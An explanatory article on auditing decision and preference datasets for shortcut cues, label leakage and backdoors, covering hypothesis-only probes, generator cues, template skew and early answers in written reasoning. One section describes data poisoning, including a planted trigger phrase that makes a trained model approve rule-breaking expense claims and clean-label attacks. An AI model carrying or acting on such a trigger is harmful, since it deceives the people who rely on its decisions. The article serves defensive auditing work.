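# Shortcut cues, label leakage and backdoors in decision datasets: how to test for them and when to fail a dataset

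## What a decision dataset is and how a cue can give away the decision

A decision dataset is a collection of cases, each of which describes a situation and records a decision about it, such as whether to approve a claim, whether a statement is true, or which of two responses to prefer. Many datasets also include written reasoning that leads from the situation to the decision. Developers use the cases to train AI models to decide new cases in the same way, or to test existing models. The recorded decision is called the label, and the part of the case that the decision should depend on is called the evidence.

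Both uses assume that a model that gives the right label based it on the evidence. The assumption fails when something else in the case gives the label away. Training can then teach the model to use the giveaway instead of the rule, and a model that can't do the task can score well on a test.

An invented example dataset contains 1,200 requests to change an account, 600 labelled approve and 600 labelled escalate. Each case has a message, an account record, written reasoning and a decision. The rule is to escalate when the message conflicts with the record. Finding a conflict requires reading both, so the message alone should not reveal the decision. Someone who saw only the messages should do no better than chance.

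### Cues, leaks and backdoors

A cue is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but is not a reason for the decision. Suppose an insurer's staff wrote longer write-ups for refused claims than for approved ones. Length is not a reason to refuse a claim, but a model that refuses every claim with a long write-up will often match the label. A model takes a shortcut when it reaches the label by using a cue instead of the intended reasoning.

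*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) formally defines a feature *a* and a label *y* as a spurious pair when P(*y* | *a*) ≠ P(*y*), that is, when the label is more or less frequent among cases with the feature than in the whole dataset. If the insurer refused 50% of all claims but 75% of the long ones, length and refusal would be a spurious pair. Valid reasons for refusal also meet this definition, because claims on expired policies, for example, would be refused more often than claims overall. Someone who knows the decision rule therefore has to separate the cues from the reasons among the features that the inequality identifies.

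A cue in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. In MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (an odds ratio of 2.86), but this doesn't show whether a model trained on MultiNLI relies on the word. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for reliance by editing ten such features out of the text and checking how the predictions changed. They confirmed reliance on nine of them in the language model BERT and on six in its relative RoBERTa, although both had the same training data.

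Testing on held-back cases does not expose a shortcut if those cases contain it too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance on pictures that broke the pattern. Only the pictures that broke the pattern could reveal that it had learned position instead of shape. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, makes the same objection to the usual random split into 80% training and 20% test cases, because the shortcut is equally present in both parts.

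Label leakage is more direct, because the label, or a proxy for it, appears in text the model reads before it should have worked out the decision. Suppose each file in a set of loan applications has a field for the date of the refusal letter. The field is blank for every approved loan, so a model can tell the decision from that field alone. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, gives a medical example in which a model predicts sepsis from a patient's antibiotics. Doctors typically prescribe the antibiotics after the diagnosis, so the prescription is a proxy for the outcome. Such a leak results from the decision, whereas a cue is only correlated with it, so the leak tends to match the decision nearly every time it appears.

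Researchers often use "leakage" more broadly. *REFORMS* applies it to any spurious relationship between inputs and target that comes from collecting, sampling, processing or modelling the data, so the long insurance claims would count too. Leakage in this sense is widespread. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gathers surveys from 17 fields in which errors affected 329 papers. It also re-examines research on predicting civil wars. Every paper that claimed complex models outperformed older statistical ones failed to reproduce because of leakage, and readers could not have caught any of these errors from the papers' text.

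A backdoor is a planted link between a rare trigger and a decision, and it does nothing when the trigger is absent. Suppose a contractor who supplies expense claims adds the phrase "per the Lisbon memo" to a dozen claims that break the rules, and labels them "approve". A model trained on the set may handle ordinary claims correctly but approve any claim that contains the phrase. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes rarity part of its definition because a trigger that was common in normal use would disturb the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. NIST also describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker cannot change the labels and plants the trigger in correctly labelled examples. These attacks typically need more planted examples, but rechecking every label will not reveal them.

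The three defects differ in ways that decide which test can find them.

| | Shortcut cue | Label leakage | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Accident | Accident | Attack |
| Frequency | Common | Common, sometimes in every case | Rare |
| Usual place | Situation, sometimes reasoning or metadata | Reasoning or metadata | Any text the attacker can supply, most usefully the situation |
| What can find it | A simple model that sees only surface features or part of the case | A check of what each field and each line of reasoning discloses before the decision | A search for rare strings or circumstances tied to one label |

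How often a cue appears matters because most tests average over the whole dataset. In a balanced set of 1,000 cases, a trigger that appears in ten of them can lift a guessing model from 500 correct answers to about 505, which is far too small a change to notice. Planted triggers therefore need a separate search. It also matters where a cue appears, because a test that covers only the messages cannot find a leak in the metadata.

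Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) proved that without assumptions about the data's distribution, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. A tester who finds an odd phrase tied to one label can report the link, but has to look at who supplied the cases to learn whether anyone put the phrase there on purpose.

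### Clever Hans and the 2018 finding

Psychologists met this problem before computer scientists did. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof, and in 1904 an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran tests that varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, which he reported in *Clever Hans* (1907). Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% of the time when the questioner didn't. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when the questioner was in view and 6% of 35 when the questioner was out of sight. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number.

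An earlier round with smaller blinders was much less clear, because in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those right. The horse's owner counted such trials as ones without sight, which would have led to the conclusion that Hans needed no visual signal. The same mistake is possible when part of a case is incompletely hidden from a model.

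A similar case came up in language research in 2018. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers took a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The label describes the relation between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal very little about it, just as the message alone should reveal nothing about the decision in the account dataset.

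Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test items, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. Negation words, for example, were strongly associated with contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and got 69.0% on SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model clearly beat the most-common-label score on six of the ten datasets but showed no gain on the other four. On one of the six, it reached 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

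Models that saw both sentences appeared to benefit from the same cues. The best of three that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test, but 72.7% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues, although some of those items may simply be harder. They also pointed out that a cue does not make any single example incorrect. The sentence about the woman who takes no money for her sticks really does contradict the caption. The problem is only how often negation and contradiction occur together, so a reviewer could approve all 550,000 pairs one at a time and miss it.

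Replacing the crowd workers with language models did not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 88% on items written by GPT-4, against 72% on SNLI's own items. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that giveaway cues persist in current benchmarks well beyond language inference.

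The hypothesis-only classifier is a probe, which is a test that checks whether the decision can be recovered by an unintended route, or whether changing a cue changes the decisions. A partial-input probe is a model trained to predict the label without the evidence. For the account dataset, this model would read the messages but not the records.

### How to read a probe's score

Accuracy is the share of cases a probe gets right, and it means little unless compared with the score available by chance. For example, in ADD-1, one of the datasets Poliak and colleagues tested, a single label covers 85.27% of the test items. Their hypothesis-only model chose that label every time, so its 85.27% accuracy is not evidence of a serious defect in the dataset. In the account dataset the two labels are equally common, so chance is 50%.

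AUC ("area under the curve") avoids this problem. Most probes give each case a score, such as an estimated probability that the label is escalate. AUC is the chance that a random positive case (here, escalate) scores higher than a random negative one (approve), with ties counting as half. Suppose three escalate cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three approve cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The escalate case scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe that gives every case the same score also gets 0.5, however unbalanced the labels are. Namjoo and colleagues use AUC as their main measure because on some datasets a high accuracy only matched the share of the most common label.

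A probe's score must not come from remembering cases. Cross-validation prevents this while still using every case. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the 1,200 cases into five groups, or folds, of 240, then trains a probe on four folds and tests it on the fifth. The tester repeats this with a new probe until every fold has been tested, so each case is scored by a probe that never trained on it.

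Related cases have to stay in the same fold. If two cases share a template, or one is a rewording of the other, a random split will often put one in training and the other in the test, where the probe can recognise it. Namjoo and colleagues, whose data paired a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, kept each pair together for this reason. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured what happens when copies of test rows get into the training data, using a corpus of 2,047 datasets. Scores rose for all six algorithms, and rose most for those best able to memorise individual rows. Roth used tabular data, so the effects may differ in size for text. But the reason for grouping still applies, as does Roth's warning that random folds hide the structure that would reveal the mistake.

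Even a well-built probe's accuracy varies by chance from one sample of cases to another. The typical size of this variation is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent cases. With 1,200 cases, a probe that only guesses has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so its accuracy will fall between roughly 47% and 53% in 95% of samples.

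A confidence bound accounts for this uncertainty. The upper 95% bound is approximately the measured accuracy plus 1.645 standard errors. Over repeated samples, a bound calculated this way would be above the true accuracy about 95% of the time. A probe that scores 52% on 1,200 cases has an upper bound of about 54%. The same score on 100 cases has an upper bound of about 60%, which is high enough to allow for a substantial cue, so a low score on a small dataset is weak evidence that the dataset is clean.

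The formula is too optimistic when cases are related, since ten rewordings of one request carry less information than ten separate requests. A popular alternative calculates the interval from the spread of scores across folds, but the folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent. Roth found that nominal 95% intervals built this way contained the true value only about 55% of the time. A better method is to keep the held-out scores, resample whole groups of related cases with replacement, and recalculate the AUC at least a thousand times. The upper bound is the value that 95% of the recalculated AUCs fall below. This bound leaves out the variation from retraining the probe, which can be roughly estimated by repeating the cross-validation with several different divisions into folds.

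## Where giveaway cues come from when a dataset is built

A tester who knows how a dataset was built can guess many of its cues before training any probes. Collecting cases, writing them, generating responses, filling in templates and reusing older data each tend to leave their own cues.

### Collecting the cases

Dataset builders often take cases from files written after the decision. Legal researchers, for example, use court texts to train models that predict which statutes apply to a set of facts. The ILSI dataset holds more than 66,000 case descriptions from India's Supreme Court and High Courts, labelled with the relevant sections of the Indian Penal Code. ECtHR_B holds 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, labelled with the articles of the human rights convention that a state allegedly violated.

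Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, inspected random cases from both datasets and found some that name the statutes the model is supposed to predict. One ILSI case mentions an arrest under "Sections 302/34 and 452", and its labels are sections 302, 34 and 452. One of the European cases names two of its three labelled articles. Pawar and colleagues did not count how many cases have this leak.

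They attribute the leak to the automatic construction of both datasets. A description of a dispute that has not yet reached a court would contain only facts, but a program that copies text from court documents can also copy references to the law. They masked every number in the text to remove the leak. Masking hides dates and sums of money too, but courts cite statutes in so many ways that a narrower filter would miss some. The account dataset would have the same defect if its builder exported the records after staff had handled the requests and the records of escalated requests included a note from the fraud team.

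Giveaway cues also arise when a builder collects the examples for each label from a different source. A widely used corpus of real and fake news takes its 21,417 real articles from a single newswire and its 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a classifier on the subject field alone. It got an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of 1.000, the maximum, because the real and fake articles share no subject values. The newswire's name also appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

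Verma removed these obvious giveaways by dropping the subject field, the newswire's name and 6,251 duplicate articles, but F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The remaining signal was a house style spread over many words, and deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.926. On LIAR, an independent collection of short fact-checked claims, models trained on the news corpus had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57. The change from whole articles to short claims may account for part of the drop, but the models had clearly learned little about truth that transferred to other data.

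Pooling published datasets can have the same effect. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 sets of prompts to train detectors of malicious requests to AI systems. Six of the sets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising where a prompt came from was often enough to label it. A classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. One detector's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole source at a time. Some of that loss may come from unfamiliar kinds of attack. A gap of 12.5 points also remained on five sources that contained both labels, so the single-label sources don't explain the whole effect.

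As with other shortcuts, a random split does not expose this defect, and the model's mistakes can look reasonable. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) describes a classifier whose mistakes often had a biological explanation, such as confusing one gene with a closely related gene. But laboratories tend to study related genes together, so a classifier that only recognises the laboratory will make the same mistakes.

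### Writing positives and negatives by different methods

Dataset builders who write their own cases often produce the right answers by one method and the wrong ones by another. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected response. An expert wrote the accepted response in 4,899 of them (91%), while a process using several language models produced the rejected responses. Because authorship matches quality in most of the pairs, a model can do well in training by learning to recognise an expert's prose.

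Correct and invented answers can differ in something as simple as length, as they do in the benchmark HaluEval. A builder can avoid much of this difference by editing right answers into wrong ones, although the edits can also leave traces. Written reasoning has a similar problem if the writer already knew the decision and wrote the reasoning to reach it.

### Drawing chosen and rejected responses from different models

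A preference dataset consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers train a model on these pairs to produce responses more like the chosen ones. The two responses often come from different models, which may have recognisable habits.

*TOUMAII* (2026), a set of 4.5 million pairs about calling software tools, takes each chosen response from an existing dataset and each rejected one from a small language model. Small models make natural errors, such as leaving out an argument. However, the pipeline keeps a pair whenever a simple check finds that the two responses differ, so a rejected response could be as good as the chosen one. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for models that score long responses, many of the chosen responses come from proprietary models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models.

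In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how far such habits can give away the label in EmoPrefer, a benchmark about emotion in video. Each case has a clip, two descriptions of its emotion written by different AI systems, and a label showing which description a human annotator preferred. A model that predicts the label is supposed to check both descriptions against the clip. The audit used 1,625 pairs from the benchmark's second version, after excluding 471 labelled "same". Seven AI systems, or generators, wrote the descriptions.

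Yang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of their generators. It had no access to the text, the video or the sound. They compared it with judges, 7-billion-parameter language models they had fine-tuned to predict the preference. The scores below are weighted F1 out of 100. As a baseline, a probe that used only the generator names scored 47.3 when those names were shuffled.

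| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs where the label contradicts the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Judge with text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Judge with text, 12 video frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Judge with text, 16 video frames and sound | 67.2 | 64.9 | 31.2 |

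The logistic regression scored 65.8 on the full set, compared with 66.5 to 67.2 for the main judges, and the confidence intervals overlap. The judges never saw the generators' names, but they could have inferred them from the writing. A classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies identified a description's generator 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

The generator's identity was a useful cue because annotators preferred some generators much more than others. Generators' win rates, meaning the share of their descriptions that annotators preferred, ranged from 32% to 79%. Yang and colleagues tried a rule that always picks the generator with the higher win rate, calculated only from pairs outside the test fold. The rule matched the human label on 1,073 of the 1,625 pairs, or 66%. A model can therefore reach the usual score without checking either description against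 the video. This doesn't prove that annotators chose on style, because a better generator should win more often.

The other 552 pairs are counter-cue cases, in which the cue points to the wrong decision. The trained judges followed the win rate on 63 to 80% of these pairs. The text-only judge did so on 80%, and the two judges with video and sound on 73% and 69%. Only one person labelled each pair, so some labels may be wrong, and a judge that disagreed with those could have been right. But the judges did far worse than random guessing, which is hard to explain unless they relied on something that correlates with the win rate. A related model that was not trained on EmoPrefer's labels also followed the win rate on 64% of these pairs, so a judge can have this bias without learning it from the dataset.

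Matching the lengths of the descriptions did not help, because length was not the main cue. On the 310 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 15%, the length-only probe fell from 56.1 to 40.0, but the generator-only probe fell only from 65.5 to 63.6, and the judges still scored about 65. Each of these pairs still came from two generators with recognisable styles and different win rates. Length did not explain the win rates either, since the generator with the longest descriptions won 63% of the time and the most successful one won 79%.

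The first version of EmoPrefer could not have separated the length cue from the generator cue. It had only two generators, and only one of its 563 usable pairs had descriptions of similar length. A probe given only description length scored 79.7, the same as a probe given only the generator's identity.

### Letting one pair of models decide the label

In EmoPrefer, a person chose between the descriptions, so every generator won some pairs and lost others. Some builders save the cost of a judge by taking two models from the same family and always labeling the larger model's response as chosen. This relies on the delta learning hypothesis, that a consistent difference in quality is enough to train on.

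Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed mathematically why a fixed pair creates cues. Let *p*₁ be the share of the larger model's responses that have some feature, such as bullet points, and *p*₂ the share of the smaller model's. If the models write independently, the best rule that uses only this feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

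½ + ½ |*p*₁ − *p*₂|.

Suppose the chosen response always comes from the larger model, which uses bullet points in 70% of its responses, and the rejected one comes from the smaller model, which uses them in 30%. Only the chosen response has bullet points in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. In another 42%, both responses have them or neither does, and a random guess is right half the time. Picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when that doesn't settle it, is therefore right in 49% + 21% = 70% of pairs without any check of quality. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this figure, because the two models still use bullet points at the same rates.

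An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in coding, the two differences may cancel out. A model in training can still distinguish mathematics from code and learn a different shortcut for each.

To test this, Curci and colleagues started from an existing preference dataset in which a language model had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts and generated new responses with five fixed pairs of models. In the original dataset, the chosen response was the longer one 55% of the time, and the median difference was 64 characters. In two pairs of Qwen3 models, the larger model's response was longer in about 82% of cases, by a median of 510 and 524 characters. In a Gemma 2 pair, it was longer in 87% of cases, by a median of 723 characters.

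Two OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference, but formatting could still reveal which response was chosen. On school mathematics problems, a classifier given only 11 features, such as bold text and the marker before the final answer, separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUC of 0.83 for one of these pairs. For another pair of models, its AUC was 1.00.

Curci and colleagues then trained models on each dataset with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. With the fixed pairs, the models learned to favour the chosen responses more reliably during training, by about 27%, but improved less on separate benchmarks. The table gives the average change in benchmark score, in percentage points.

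| Model in training | Original data, many generators and a judge | One fixed pair (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Using more generators improved three of the four models, but none did as well as with the original data. For the nine-generator data, Curci and colleagues also changed how they ranked the generators, using benchmark results instead of model size because size is a poor guide to quality across families. Much of the gain came from a single test of instruction following, on which Qwen1.5-4B improved by 9.11 points, while its score on school mathematics fell by 3.11. The researchers did not remove the formatting cues and retrain, because the cues vary too much between subjects to list in advance.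 The results are therefore consistent with the models having learned the generators' habits, but don't prove it.

The length gap is small in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that its chosen responses average 956 characters and its rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. These figures probably include the earlier turns of each conversation, which would make the responses themselves shorter. Both versions share those turns, so including them doesn't affect the average gap of 16 characters, which is much smaller than the gaps of more than 500 characters in the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 data.

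Length can help a model predict which response was chosen even when the average gap in length is small. When Oprea and Bâra added length as a feature to a model that already read the text, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.74 to 0.77. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) also found that chosen responses are generally longer across 14 common preference datasets, and attributes this to people often preferring more detail. Length may then partly reflect a valid reason for the preference, so a tester has to check whether the longer response is actually better.

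### Using templates

Templates let a builder produce thousands of cases with little effort, but a template can reveal the answer if most of its cases have the same label. NegBench, a benchmark about negation in image captions, has this problem. *DEPICT* (2026), which checks images by asking yes-or-no questions about their captions, found that "no" was the expected answer to 34.7% of the questions it generated from NegBench. The share was 86.8% for captions from the negation template, 47.1% for a hybrid template and 0.4% for affirmative captions. Someone who knew only the template could be right 86.8% of the time by answering "no" for negation captions and 99.6% of the time by answering "yes" for affirmative ones.

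A builder therefore has to balance the answers within each template as well as across the dataset. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about industrial machines, does this for a smaller version of its question set. The correct answers to its anomaly questions could be spread evenly over the option letters and still be the same type of fault too often, so the selection process balances each template on whatever determines its answer, which for these questions is the type of fault.

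The words that fill a template can also be skewed. *CausalFlip* (2026) pairs similar cause-and-effect questions with opposite answers, which should stop a model from answering by topic. But some events, such as certain weather conditions, can appear more often in one category of pairs than in another, so a model could learn to associate them with a label.

In multiple-choice questions, the position of the right answer can be a cue. A language model wrote the questions in *VietMed-MCQ* (2026), a test of traditional Vietnamese medicine, and put the right answer at option B in 50.3% of them and at option D in 7.2%. Always choosing B would score about twice the 25% expected from random guessing. The video benchmark VSI-Bench also has skewed answers.

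### Reusing an older dataset

A builder who reuses a dataset also inherits its defects. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 38.2% of the language model benchmarks it reviewed reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Adding new cases to an old set dilutes a cue but does not remove it. A builder who copies only the text and labels may also lose the notes that would explain where the cue came from.

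Evidence from image recognition suggests that defects can become more frequent when datasets are reused. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated that the share of wrong labels in several benchmarks derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, was 1.7 to 5.8 times the share in ImageNet itself. Wrong labels are not cues, so cues may not increase by the same factor, but both can pass unnoticed from one dataset to the next.

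*OpenDataArena* (2025) traced training datasets back to their sources and found some that contained whole test benchmarks. One set of programming problems, for example, included a version of LiveCodeBench, a standard coding test. Other builders then made new datasets from such sets, so a buyer may own test questions without knowing it. A model trained on them could recall the answers, and its test score would be a poor measure of its ability to solve new problems.

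### A checklist for construction choices

The builder's records can narrow the search for cues. If the records are missing, the tester should treat every row below as possible.

| Construction choice | Cue or leak to suspect | What to ask the builder for |
|---|---|---|
| Copying cases from files written after the decision | Statutes, notes or fields that disclose the outcome | When each field and passage was written, relative to the decision |
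| Collecting each label from a different source, or pooling datasets | House style, topic, formatting and source names | The number of cases with each label from each source |
| Writing positives and negatives by different methods | The author's style, or length | Who or what wrote each answer, and with which instructions |
| Editing positives to make negatives | Traces of the edit | Both versions of each edited case |
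| Writing the reasoning with the decision already known | Wording that points to the decision too early | Whether the writer saw the label first |
| Taking chosen and rejected responses from different models | The generator's style, formatting and length | The generator of every response, and each generator's win rate |
| Always choosing the same model's response | Any habit that differs between the two models, including within one subject | The names of the two models, and their responses sorted by subject |
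| Filling in templates | The template, the words that fill it and the position of the answer | Label counts for each template, filler word and position |
| Reusing an older dataset | Every cue in the older set, and test questions in the training data | The name and version of each parent dataset, and its known defects |

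## When the written reasoning gives away the answer

Written reasoning is harder to test than the rest of a case, because it is supposed to lead to the decision. A good argument makes its conclusion obvious by the end, so a classifier that predicts nearly every label from the complete reasoning is not evidence of a defect. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did not think that giving away the label made an explanation bad. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, they estimated that human explanations do this about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of explanations for commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, which adds explanations to the SNLI sentence pairs.

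A tester can instead check whether the decision appears before the argument for it. In the account dataset, one reasoning text might open with "This request should be escalated" and then mention that the postcodes differ. Another might compare the postcodes first and end with the decision. Both are correct, and a reviewer would probably accept either. But a language model writes one word at a time, each depending on the words before it. A model trained on texts of the first kind learns to pick the decision before it has written any reasoning, so the reasoning can't affect the choice.

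### Earlier measures of leaking explanations

Researchers first tried to discount the leak. Hase and colleagues wanted to measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer, apart from any help it gives by restating that answer. Their observer was a second language model, which predicted the answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. They counted an explanation as leaking if the observer correctly predicted the model's answer from the explanation alone.

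Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the gain in the observer's accuracy from adding the explanation to the input, calculated separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and then averaged:

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

If explanations raised accuracy from 60% to 95% in the leaking group and from 60% to 70% in the other, LAS would be (35 + 10)/2 = 22.5 points. Weighting the two groups equally stops the leaking group, which is usually larger, from dominating the result.

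To check the observer, three of the researchers did its task themselves on 600 cases. They could tell the answer from the explanation alone in 428 cases, and the observer missed 87 of those. In a separate test, crowd workers rated the quality of explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Reviewers who approve reasoning texts for their quality may therefore favour texts that leak the answer.

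LAS has no value when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, designed a measure that still works in that situation. It has three steps:

1. A small classifier learns to predict the label from the explanations alone, and the tester finds the words that influence it most. A small model is preferable because it can pick up giveaway words but can't follow an argument.
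2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, while the recorded label stays the same.
3. An evaluation model trains on the original and rewritten versions together, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.

The RORA score is the average increase in the log-probability of the correct label when the evaluation model reads the explanation as well as the question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, using explanations with and without deliberate leaks.

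| Explanation | RORA score | Score without the three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Relevant facts, then the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| Question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| The answer only | 0.038 | 0.673 |

With the three steps, adding the answer to the facts barely changed the score, and explanations without facts scored low. Without the three steps, the bare answer scored more than five times as high as the facts.

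Both measures estimate how useful an explanation is after accounting for the leaked answer. Neither depends on where the leak occurs, so an explanation that gives its reasoning before the answer could get the same score as one that opens with the answer.

### Answer position and the answer-first rate

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured where the leak occurs. The answer position is the distance from the start of the reasoning to the first mention of the correct answer, divided by the length of the reasoning. If a 500-word text first gives the answer at word 60, the position is 0.12. A text is answer-first if its position is below 0.2, and the answer-first rate is the share of such texts in the dataset:

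answer-first rate = (texts with answer position below 0.2) / (all texts)

Some texts will state the answer early for reasons other than leakage, so the rate of early answers needs a baseline. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for the first statement of the answer in more than 63,000 correct reasoning texts by 12 models. The median first statement came 87% of the way through the text for competition mathematics, 88% for graduate-level science questions and 89% for law school admission puzzles. Between 10% and 16% of the texts stated the answer before the halfway point.

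Lee and colleagues found much earlier answers in mathematical reasoning by a model that had not seen the answer. The answer's median position was 0.59, and the answer-first rate was 26.6%. The two studies used different models, problems and rules for what counts as stating the answer, so neither study's figures can serve as a general norm. The best baseline is reasoning about the same kind of case, by a writer who has not seen the label, measured with the same method.

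Very short texts need a different cut-off. The first fifth of a three-sentence text is less than one sentence, so it may be better to check whether the decision comes before the first piece of evidence.

### Finding the first statement of the answer

The simplest way to locate the answer is string matching, which means searching the text for the answer itself or for phrases such as "the answer is". This works well when the answer is distinctive, like the number 8281, but badly for decisions such as approve and escalate. Both words can appear before any decision is made, as in "The question is whether to approve or escalate". A decision to escalate can also be worded differently, as in "this one needs a second look from the fraud team".

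The alternative is a model judge, a language model that identifies where the text reaches an answer. Roytburg and colleagues used string matching for mathematics and a judge for the two multiple-choice sets. Their judge read one sentence at a time, with the preceding context. It output an option's letter if the sentence concluded that the option was the answer, and N if the sentence only listed, tested, doubted or rejected options.

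They checked both methods against sentences they had labelled by hand. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sentences that state the answer, and recall is the share of sentences stating the answer that the method flagged.

| Questions | Method | Sentences labelled | Real statements | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | String matching | 100 | 29 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
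| Science | Model judge | 37 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Law school puzzles | Model judge | 68 | 21 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

About a third of the judge's detections were false alarms. The science figures are also very uncertain, because one more miss among the seven real statements would have lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.71.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave their judge an easier task. They divided each text into ten segments, told the judge the correct answer, and asked for the earliest segment that stated it in full. They told the judge not to solve the problem or combine hints from separate places. The researchers inspected 50 results from each of two datasets and agreed with all 100. With 50 cases per dataset, the judge's error rate on either one could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

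With either method, a tester should label a random sample of texts by hand before looking at the method's output. The sample has to include texts the method didn't flag, because the flagged texts alone can't show how many early answers it missed.

Testers can also detect an early answer without searching for it, by cutting the reasoning short and asking another model to answer from what remains. Cheng and colleagues gave weaker models the first tenth of each text, then the first two tenths, and so on. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, models that had to answer immediately almost never succeeded until the text had stated the answer. In 94.5% of the runs that produced a correct response, the first one came once the text had stated the answer.

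On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, however, 64.4% of first successes came before the answer appeared in the text, because the models could often choose the right option themselves. On AIME, when the models could continue the reasoning before answering, 88% of successful runs also succeeded before the answer appeared. For a choice such as approve or escalate, a correct response to a shortened text is therefore weak evidence of a leak. The tester should make the model answer immediately, and either hide the case from it or subtract the score it gets when it sees the case without the reasoning.

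### What reasoning written towards a known answer does to a model

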